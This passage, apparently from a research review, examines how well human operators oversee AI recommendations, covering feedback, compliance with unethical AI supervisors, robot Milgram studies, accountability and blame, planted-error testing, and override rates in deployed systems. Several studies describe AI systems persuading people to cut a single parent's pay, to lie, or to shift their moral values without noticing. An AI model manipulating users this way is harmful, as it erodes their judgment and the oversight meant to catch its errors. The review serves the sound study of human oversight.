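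Practice might help people catch wrong recommendations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. In those studies, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than either did alone. In the others, they tended to do slightly worse than the best of the two alone, though the difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain in studies that gave feedback (*g* = 0.30) and a loss in those that didn't (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

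### How real oversight would differ

Some features of these experiments probably make people look worse than working operators would be. Holbrook's participants, for example, had no military training. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. The doctors in Pakistan were less resilient, so expertise helps but doesn't guarantee that people will catch wrong advice.

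Most participants also had very little other information. Someone classifying a recorded heart sound can't ask whether the patient gets breathless on the stairs, whereas a doctor on a ward can, and may also find out within a day or two whether the recommendation was right. That advantage is smaller in other jobs. A drone operator may never learn who was in the van that was hit, and a caseworker who removes a child won't see what would have happened at home.

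High error rates distort the results in both directions. The AI was wrong in 30% of the test mammograms and half the altered sets of diagnostic cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If a system errs in 1% of cases instead of 30%, and operators catch the same share of errors, only a thirtieth as many errors get through. But operators would probably catch a smaller share, because the radiologists deferred to the AI after only ten correct suggestions, and a working system might supply thousands before its first serious mistake.

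The effect of simulated stakes is harder to predict. People may check more carefully when a real patient could die, but they may also be more afraid of wrongly overruling the AI system.

Other differences suggest that real oversight works less well than it did in these experiments. Participants could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked, had no other patients waiting, and had not just worked a night shift. Years of working with AI may also weaken the unaided judgment that rescued most cases in these experiments. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

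Real malfunctions are also likely to be subtler than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. If most participants failed to notice that, they would have little chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 96% to 90%, or a fault that affects only one group of patients. A hospital that compares the AI's outputs with outcomes across thousands of patients could detect either, even if none of its doctors suspected a problem.

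## Experiments on following immoral advice and instructions from AI

In the experiments on wrong recommendations, participants had to work out whether the AI had its facts right. But an operator can have all the facts and still think the recommended action is morally wrong, like the doctor whose system recommends sedating a patient who has asked to stay awake. Researchers have studied this conflict by having an AI or a robot tell people to lie, give electric shocks or cut a single parent's pay.

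### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

Four experiments with 1,701 people compared unethical instructions from AI and human supervisors. In the first three, each participant played a human resources officer who had to cut the salary of Jamie Williams, a single parent, by up to $5,000. The supervisor was either a person called Alex Davie or a program called CompNet, and controlled the participant's performance reviews and promotions. After the participant proposed a figure, the supervisor told them to cut $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work.

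The fourth experiment used real money. Participants recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner, whom they believed to be an unemployed single parent taking part in the same study. The supervisor told them to give 8 cents.

The researchers measured how far participants moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's, with 100% meaning full compliance.

| Experiment | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
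|---|---|---|
| 1. Salary cut | 24% | 31% |
| 2. Salary cut, two kinds of AI | 27% (basic), 27% (with emotions) | 37% |
| 3. Salary cut, two kinds of human | 27% | 42% (thoughtful), 26% (unfeeling and poor at planning) |
| 4. Bonus | 29% | 40% |

Based on the averages in the first experiment, someone who initially proposed a $1,000 cut would have raised it to about $1,760 in response to the AI and $1,980 in response to the human. The difference between the AI's and the human's influence was small, at 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.29 in the fourth, and the AI still persuaded people to treat a single parent worse.

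The researchers attribute the lower compliance with the AI to *perceived mind*, the degree to which people think a supervisor can plan, reason and feel. In the first experiment, participants rated CompNet lower on this than Alex Davie, and those who rated their supervisor higher complied more. The later experiments only partly support this explanation. Describing the AI as powerful and able to feel emotions, and giving it a human voice, did not change compliance. Describing the human as bad at empathy and planning reduced compliance to the AI's level, but that description also makes the supervisor sound incompetent. Perceived mind might still matter above some level, since participants rated even the AI with emotions well below the human.

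None of the four experiments included an ethical instruction, so we can't tell from them whether participants were resisting the wrongdoing or just the AI. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six scenario experiments on requests to do good. In one, participants imagined receiving a 10,000-yuan bonus while a colleague's child needed heart surgery, and their supervisor recommended donating 5,600 yuan. Participants moved 72% of the way towards that figure when the supervisor was human and 47% when it was an AI.

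People therefore seem to discount an AI supervisor's requests whether they are good or bad, so the weaker compliance in the salary experiments is poor evidence that an AI's involvement makes people more alert to wrongdoing. For the same reason, people may be less likely to follow a recommendation to hold fire when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from an officer.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap in compliance between human and AI supervisors to fear of being judged. When participants were told that the supervisor would evaluate their donation, they complied more with the human (72%) than with the AI (50%). When the donation would not count, average compliance fell to 26% and the gap was no longer clear. Compliance was 62% with an AI that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie" and 42% with one described impersonally as "CyBer". Participants only said what they would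 do with imaginary money and time, so real donations might be lower.

### Robots in Milgram's experiment

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. More than half of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder version in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, with a humanoid robot giving the orders to 20 people and a professor giving them to another 20.

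Ethical limits on such research allowed only ten buttons, up to 150 volts. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The robot's authority may also have come from the people who put it there. Participants knew they were in a university study, and many probably assumed that the researchers would not let anyone come to harm. A nurse may assume the same about a hospital that has approved a prescribing system.

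People have been less willing to continue boring tasks for a robot than for a human. In a study by Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), *Placing robots in positions of authority*, participants changed the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000 files. About 46% kept going for the robot and 86% for the human experimenter. In a later study of tedious work by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, the figures were 63% and 75%, and people also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. Changing file extensions is harmless, so these studies don't test whether people would obey a robot against their conscience.

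How hard it is to stop may matter more for an operator than whether the orders come from a robot or a professor. Across variants of Milgram's experiment, an average of about 11% of people continued to the highest shock when they could stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55% when they had to confront him. Having to telephone an annoyed manager to override a recommendation is more like confronting the experimenter than pressing a button is.

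Orders can also change how people experience their own actions. In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, with real, painful shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of causing the outcome when they were ordered to give a shock than when they chose freely. The researchers measured this indirectly, by how close together in time people perceived an action and its result. The commander was human, so an AI's instructions might not have the same effect.

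### Advice about moral dilemmas

An AI that gives advice cannot punish people for ignoring it, but its advice can still influence them. For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people in May 2023 whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people (the footbridge dilemma). Participants first read advice for or against pushing, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". Some participants saw the advice without its supporting argument.

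When ChatGPT gave reasons for its advice, 70% of people approved of pushing if it advised pushing, and 27% if it advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral advisor's advice had about the same effect, with or without reasons. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than people who followed the moral advisor rated the advisor's.

Krügel and colleagues think that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful choice. The effect may be inflated, because the analysis included only participants who correctly remembered both the adviser and the advice. The same team had also previously found advice to be unusually influential in the footbridge dilemma.

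A later experiment seems to show that reasons do matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) divided 165 people in Russia into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas. One group answered without outside influence. Another answered on a video call after hearing several other people, all secretly working for the researchers, give the same answer. The other two groups heard an answer from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, and one of these groups also heard a one- or two-sentence justification. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary).

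The researchers measured conformity as the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The averages were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The gap between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the human majority and the AI with reasons could well be.

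These scores are hard to interpret, however. Venerina and colleagues write that the predicted answers came from the group that nobody had influenced. If so, a low score would mean that a participant had stuck to ordinary opinion, and the AI that gave reasons would have had less influence. Their conclusion that it had more influence makes sense only if the predicted answers were actually the scripted ones.

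The paper is also inconsistent about what the AI advised. The methods section describes the scripted answers as deontological, meaning they follow moral rules even when breaking them would save more people. Yet one sample justification favours the option that "preserves more lives", and the discussion describes people moving towards utilitarian choices, which aim for the best overall outcome. The researchers call the scripted answers "counter-normative", but they chose them to oppose the typical answers of the uninfluenced group. People can reasonably defend either answer to many of these dilemmas, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI talked anyone into something harmful.

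Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them on individual forms. In the human-majority group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Most people in the first group were apparently going along in public with something they didn't believe. One participant who heard the AI without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." This fits Xu's finding about fear of being judged. If the AI with reasons did change people's answers, it probably changed their minds as well, so a manager who later asked them in private would not find hidden doubts.

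The two studies may differ on the effect of giving reasons because of how often people heard the advice. Krügel's participants read one recommendation on one hard case, while Venerina's repeatedly heard an AI give answers they found strange. Some of Venerina's participants who got no reasons concluded that the AI was badly trained. An operator who sees many of a system's recommendations is more like Venerina's participants, so plausible reasons could keep the operator from noticing that the system's priorities are wrong.

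### When the advice pays

People are more tempted to follow immoral advice when it is profitable. In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and reporting a six £3, though only a tenth of participants received this money. Honest reports would average 3.5, but people who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some lied without being advised to.

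AI-written advice to lie raised the average to 4.59, and human-written advice to lie raised it to 4.58. AI-written advice to be honest did no better than no advice, leaving the average at 4.00. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie did not change its effect. An "AI-generated" label would therefore not have protected people here, even though the text came from GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's.

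The advice seems to have worked as an excuse. People who read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable than people who read advice to be honest did (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). They still accepted most of the responsibility for what they reported, and assigned about as much to an AI adviser as to a human one.

No identifiable person lost anything in this task, and a doctor doesn't earn a bonus for giving a dangerous dose. But a deployer can give staff an incentive to follow harmful recommendations, as Robodebt's targets for debt notices did. Staff under that kind of pressure already have a motive to agree, and they can use the system's recommendation as an excuse.

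### Moral judgments that stay changed

Using a system for a long time might also change what an operator considers wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot the researchers had instructed to change the person's ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects.

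The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Among people it pushed towards leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the smaller group of 26 it pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The further change over the two weeks could be due to chance, but the original shift had not faded. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the persuasion.

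Because the chatbot always pushed towards the other end of the scale, some of the shift could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme the second time. The neutral conversations don't fully rule this out, since people's ratings before them averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses do rule it out. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, so people who change their ratings may not change their decisions.

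A conversational assistant that defends its recommendations every day is a closer match to these experiments than a prescribing system, which isn't designed to change a doctor's values. Many systems also give no arguments for their recommendations. An operator whose judgment had shifted in response to an assistant's arguments would see less reason to override or report a harmful recommendation.

### The setting closest to an operator's

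The salary experiments come closest to ordinary office work. The participant plays a professional role, knows who will suffer and is given a reason for the harm, and the supervisor can affect the participant's career. Child-protection or welfare caseworkers can be in a similar position. The bonus experiment involved no job or career, but participants believed that a real person would lose money. The die-rolling task has no visible victim, and participants in the dilemma studies only give an opinion that nobody will act on.

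The salary experiments differ from most workplaces, though, in that their AI was the boss. A hospital's prescribing system, by contrast, gives advice, and a human manager decides what happens to doctors who ignore it. If the manager expects staff to follow the system, the results for human supervisors, with whom people complied more, may be the better guide. If the manager truly leaves the choice open, an operator may find the system's bad advice easier to refuse than participants did. None of these experiments tested an AI's recommendation backed by a human manager's expectations, which is the situation most operators face.

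A field study of 62 US military cadets, who were training to command, is closer to the situation of military operators. The cadets worked for three months with an assistant, either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, and then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the assistant recommended the utilitarian option in writing, about half of the cadets, across both kinds of assistant, shifted their judgment towards it. This shift was not necessarily a mistake.

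## Experiments on accountability, blame and the design of review

Staff can tell from which decisions they have to explain whether their manager expects them to follow an AI system, so the manager rarely has to say so. Psychologists distinguish *outcome accountability*, where people answer for how a decision turned out, from *process accountability*, where they answer for how they made it. Under outcome accountability, a doctor who gave 50 mg of morphine would have to explain why the patient stopped breathing. Under process accountability, the doctor would have to explain what they checked, whether or not the patient came to harm.

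Judging a decision by its results and judging it by its reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a doctor withholds the high dose whenever it is only 76% likely to be right. A manager who looks only at results will see a doctor who repeatedly leaves patients in pain, while one who looks at the reasoning will see the same sound decision each time.

### Which kind of accountability improves checking

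In a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder only if they know before deciding that they will have to explain how they decided, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know what it wants to hear, they tend to say it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, also note that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. A doctor who answers to a manager known to like the prescribing system may therefore check it less.

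*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for a client, though without advice from an automated system. Participants who expected to explain their reasoning made fewer risky choices that would enrich themselves at the client's expense than those who expected to explain the likely outcome.

In the best-known experiment on accountability and automation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task and made them accountable for different aspects of their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Having to answer for response speed or for keeping the aircraft on target did not reduce it. Accuracy is an outcome, but students had to check the instruments to be accurate in this task, so the experiment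 doesn't show whether process accountability would have worked better.

Other tests have given mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect. When they looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

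Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a weaker intervention on participants who were shortlisting job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check the applicants' details more thoroughly, whereas telling them that the system could make errors did. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The instruction about responsibility may have failed because being told that you are responsible is different from expecting someone to question you. A hospital policy stating that "the clinician remains responsible" resembles that instruction.

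Accountability also takes time. León, Chiou and Wilkins, in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer. Sharing more doesn't show that they would catch more errors, so the result is only weak evidence about oversight. Wilkins notes in a thesis that surprisingly little research exists on accountability in work with automation. The existing experiments offer some evidence that it helps to question operators about their accuracy, but almost none that it helps to remind them that they are in charge.

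### Feeling responsible with one option or several

Holding operators to account makes little sense if they had no real alternative. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's sense of responsibility depends on how many alternatives they have. They showed 274 people videos from a simulated delivery drone, which ran into ten critical situations such as bad weather. Participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe.

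Participants left with a single action chose more accurately and faster than the others. The design guaranteed most of that accuracy, because the AI never removed the right action in the nine scored rounds. Participants left with two actions did no better than those with all six, even though the AI had eliminated four wrong actions.

In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. People who had only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else and felt they had done less to cause it. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so the one-action group had not shifted theirs to the developer.

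Participants rejected every action in 50 of 2,800 decisions (1.8%), according to the paper's breakdown by group, though the paper elsewhere gives a total of 44. Rejecting everything could not save the drone, so participants had little reason to do it, and the low rate doesn't mean that operators almost never refuse.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the result by offering "pseudo-choices", which make operators feel responsible without giving them any control. A deployer could use these to make operators a moral crumple zone. But the one-action group had a pseudo-choice, since they could reject the action but doing so had no effect, and they still felt less responsible. An operator whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" is in much the same position if rejecting has no effect. A doctor who can reject a 50 mg dose and give 5 mg instead has a real second option.

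### When correcting the AI takes work

Many workplaces make overriding a system harder than accepting its advice, often by requiring a form or a written reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that extra effort leaves more AI errors uncorrected. The experiment's results, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), were more complicated than that.

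Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and there was no clear difference after statistical adjustment.

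Extra effort therefore seems to have made people less willing to object, whether or not the objection was justified. That may be harmless for emissions data, but on the morphine ward, missing a justified objection does far more harm than making an unjustified one, so many more patients could die even if reviewers were equally accurate overall. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's outputs and another correct them. A hospital could do this by letting the doctor stop a dose with one click and asking a pharmacist to work out the right one.

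The researchers offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), by contrast, people who stood to lose money were better at discounting wrong AI advice about fake reviews. A loss that everyone faces may motivate people more than a small prize that few will win. Motivation also can't make up for a lack of knowledge. Beck's participants caught 82% of errors like mistyped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

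Most participants in these experiments were doing unfamiliar work for small payments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies that gave experts their own kind of task. But expertise doesn't always help, as shown by the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings.

### How other people judge the operator

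An operator who worries about blame needs to predict how others will judge the decision. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured such judgments using points worth real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from an AI or a person. Another 633 people, representative of the US population, could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The table shows the average number of points spent on punishment.

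| Advice the decision-maker received | Kept everything | Gave to charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Keep everything | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Give to charity | 6.1 | 1.7 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment for selfishness by only about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it by about an eighth. The punishment was the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although people assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers when the advice was followed. People who refused selfish advice received about half as much punishment as those who followed it.

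The people handing out punishment in this experiment knew which choice was selfish, whereas jurors in a malpractice case have to judge a doctor's uncertain decision after learning that it ended badly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as mock jurors and judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI system and whose patient had come to harm. Their judgments depended both on whether the treatment was standard and on whether the doctor had followed the AI. Accepting the AI's advice to provide standard care protected the doctor on both counts, but rejecting its advice to provide unusual care did not give similar protection.

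Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults an account of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if there was no AI. Learning how often the AI raised false alarms made participants more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Participants in both studies read a short description on their own, and a real jury that hears experts and deliberates might decide differently.

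### The safest choice for an operator who fears blame

Operators who care only about blame could use the threshold formula with expected blame in place of harm. If blame were proportional to harm, the threshold for giving the dose would stay at 90%.

The effects Leib and colleagues found would change this only slightly. Suppose that following the AI cuts the blame for an overdose by a fifth, and defying it raises the blame for untreated pain by an eighth. The threshold falls from 90% to about 86%. A doctor who is 76% sure would still risk less blame by withholding the dose, which is also better for the patient.

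The doctor's interests and the patient's diverge much further if the hospital questions every override but hardly any acceptances. If the doctor expects equal blame for either mistake, the threshold is 50%, so between 50% and 90% giving the dose is safer for the doctor but worse for the patient. At 76%, the doctor has a personal reason to comply whenever the blame for an overdose is less than about three times the blame for untreated pain.

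Fear of blame can also lead to too much refusal. Negligence law mostly protects a doctor who gives the usual dose. Suppose a fatal 50 mg dose would bring 99 times as much blame as leaving a patient in pain. A doctor trying to minimize blame would then give the dose only if the probability that it was safe exceeded 99%. If two independent checks had raised that probability to 98%, the doctor would still withhold the dose, even though the patient would very probably be better off with it. Fear of blame may also lead a radiologist to follow the AI too often. Jurors punish a missed cancer more harshly if the AI flagged it, so a radiologist who knows this may call back flagged patients whose scans look normal.

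Complying is usually safer for the operator when the advice is ordinary or the deployer scrutinises only overrides, but refusing may be safer when the advice breaks with normal practice. The operator can't infer from this which choice is better for the person affected. A deployer could bring the operator's interests closer to that person's by reviewing a random sample of acceptances as closely as it reviews overrides, and asking in each case what the operator checked.

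### Judging first, explanations and displayed uncertainty

Deployers can also change how operators see and review the advice. In the main experiment on cognitive forcing, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

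*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit in a task closer to official work. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness testimony, and the AI's assessment of the third was always wrong. Wrong assessments reduced people's accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgments. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk, in which people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment.

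Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit with heart sounds, so committing to an answer may help only people who trust their answer enough to defend it. Even if judging first doesn't improve decisions, it leaves a record of what operators thought before the AI influenced them. Deployers can use that record to see how often the AI changed operators' minds and whether it should have.

Explanations are easier for staff to accept, but research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that they can increase over-reliance, although they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. "High dose because of ten years of opioid prescriptions" is a useful explanation because the doctor can ask the patient about those ten years, whereas a chart of how much weight the model gave to 40 variables gives the doctor nothing to check at the bedside.

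Displaying the system's uncertainty takes almost no time. In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people rely on the AI more when its confidence was higher, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score also reflects only the uncertainty that the system can represent. For example, a system that has merged two patients' records may give a high confidence score to a dose that suits the wrong patient.

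### A second reviewer and planted errors

A second person is an expensive safeguard, and whether it helps depends on how the two people work together. In a follow-up to the flight experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in pairs. Each person or pair received six wrong directives from the automated aid and followed an average of 3.25, with no measurable difference between individuals and pairs. If two people had checked independently, each following wrong directives at that rate, and either could have stopped an action, only about 1.8 of the six would have been carried out.

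The members of each pair were far from independent, however, because both saw the same screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work on. The result is a good reason not to have a busy colleague glance at the same recommendation, but it is much weaker evidence about a second doctor who examines the patient without knowing what the system advised. Beck's results suggest choosing a second reviewer who is sceptical of AI, since sceptics missed fewer errors, though they also raised more needless objections.

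Skitka tested simpler measures at the same time. Adding the word "verify" to each directive had no effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify directives. Students who were taught about errors of omission and commission followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

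Letting people experience a system's errors may work better than describing the errors to them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen an aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Planting occasional errors in daily work could extend that experience, and research on visual search suggests this might help. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Operators may likewise miss wrong recommendations if they almost never see them.

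A hospital can also use planted errors to measure how well its review works. If it planted 100 unsafe recommendations and its doctors stopped 83, it would know their true success rate to within about seven percentage points. It should also count rejected good recommendations, because doctors who expect traps could reach a high score by refusing everything unusual. The tests take doctors' time, and staff who think management will use the results against them may resent the tests or learn to spot the fakes. A hospital can reduce that risk by telling staff about the tests in advance and using the results to judge its review process instead of individual doctors.

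## How often working operators override deployed systems

Most deployers don't know how many of their system's real outputs are wrong, so they count overrides, but an override rate means little by itself. Suppose two hospitals each receive 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Doctors at the first override 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, while doctors at the second override 1 wrong recommendation and 99 right ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 1%, but doctors miss 20 wrong recommendations at the first and 99 at the second. A hospital that deliberately plants wrong recommendations can measure what share of them its doctors catch.

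Telling the two apart requires establishing which outputs were wrong, which is especially hard with predictions. A family can be at high risk without anything happening to the child, and an operator who steps in may prevent the event that would have shown the score was right. Some systems only display a number, which staff can disregard without recording an override.

### A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare scores

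Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally provided an unusually good test of operator overrides. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An unwarranted investigation can be intrusive and damaging to a family (GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022), while a missed one can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, software has given staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted chance that the county will later remove a child from home is high enough, the software labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

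For a time, a glitch gave the software wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct inputs and checked which version the staff's decisions followed. They studied 11,802 calls, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory and overrode the label on the other 34%. When the glitch had caused the label, they overrode it 43% of the time. They were therefore better than chance at spotting false alarms, but they still investigated most of the families the software wrongly flagged.

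Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

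Staff could do this because they had other information besides the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records on the family, which the glitch had not affected. They had also learned the job before the software arrived. A doctor in the morphine example would be in a similar position if they had both patients' original files as well as the merged one. An error in the county's records would have been harder for staff to catch, since only the call could have contradicted it.

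The study has some weaknesses. It counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, but the model can be mistaken even then. Most of the errors were small. Some records changed as cases developed, so a recalculated score may occasionally reflect facts that staff didn't have during the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have mattered less than the glitch.

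Staff corrected many scores but apparently did not realize that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the glitch if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score. They also see a risk in that design, because staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

Staff overrides also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and their co-authors (2022) examined four years of the county's decisions and found that following the software alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. The difference means that the staff's departures from the score were not random, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were better for the children.

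### Systems that officials rarely overrode

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers left the software's risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases.

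That figure doesn't measure how many officers thought a level was too high, because the system didn't let them lower it. Officers supply the answers that VioGén uses, so the level already reflects much of what they know, and some of their agreement may be genuine. Compared with these officers, an Allegheny call worker starts with more information that the score leaves out.

Some women were killed after officers accepted the risk level VioGén had assigned them. In 2024, the *New York Times* described a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment, 55 of whom (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 83% of the women with active cases at the time of the article had one of those two ratings, so the score seems to have had some predictive value. To judge the officers' decisions, we would need to know how many of the 55 cases gave them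 a specific reason to raise the level, and how many other women they would have had to reclassify to catch those cases.

Polish employment offices had an even lower override rate. Their software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, and those in the third could get very little help. Advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Explanations for the low rate included too little time to consider each case, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Advisers also typed in the answers that produced the profile, so one who disagreed with a result could have entered an answer differently, which the official figure would not have counted as an override.

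| Output | What rejecting it required | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny's "mandatory" investigations | A supervisor's approval | 34% |
| VioGén's risk levels | Raising the level by hand, with no option to lower it | About 5% |
| Polish jobseekers' profiles | Changing the profile, which some managers discouraged | Under 1% |
| Claude Code's requests for single actions | Declining a prompt | 3% |
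| Claude Code's plans | Declining the plan | 39% |

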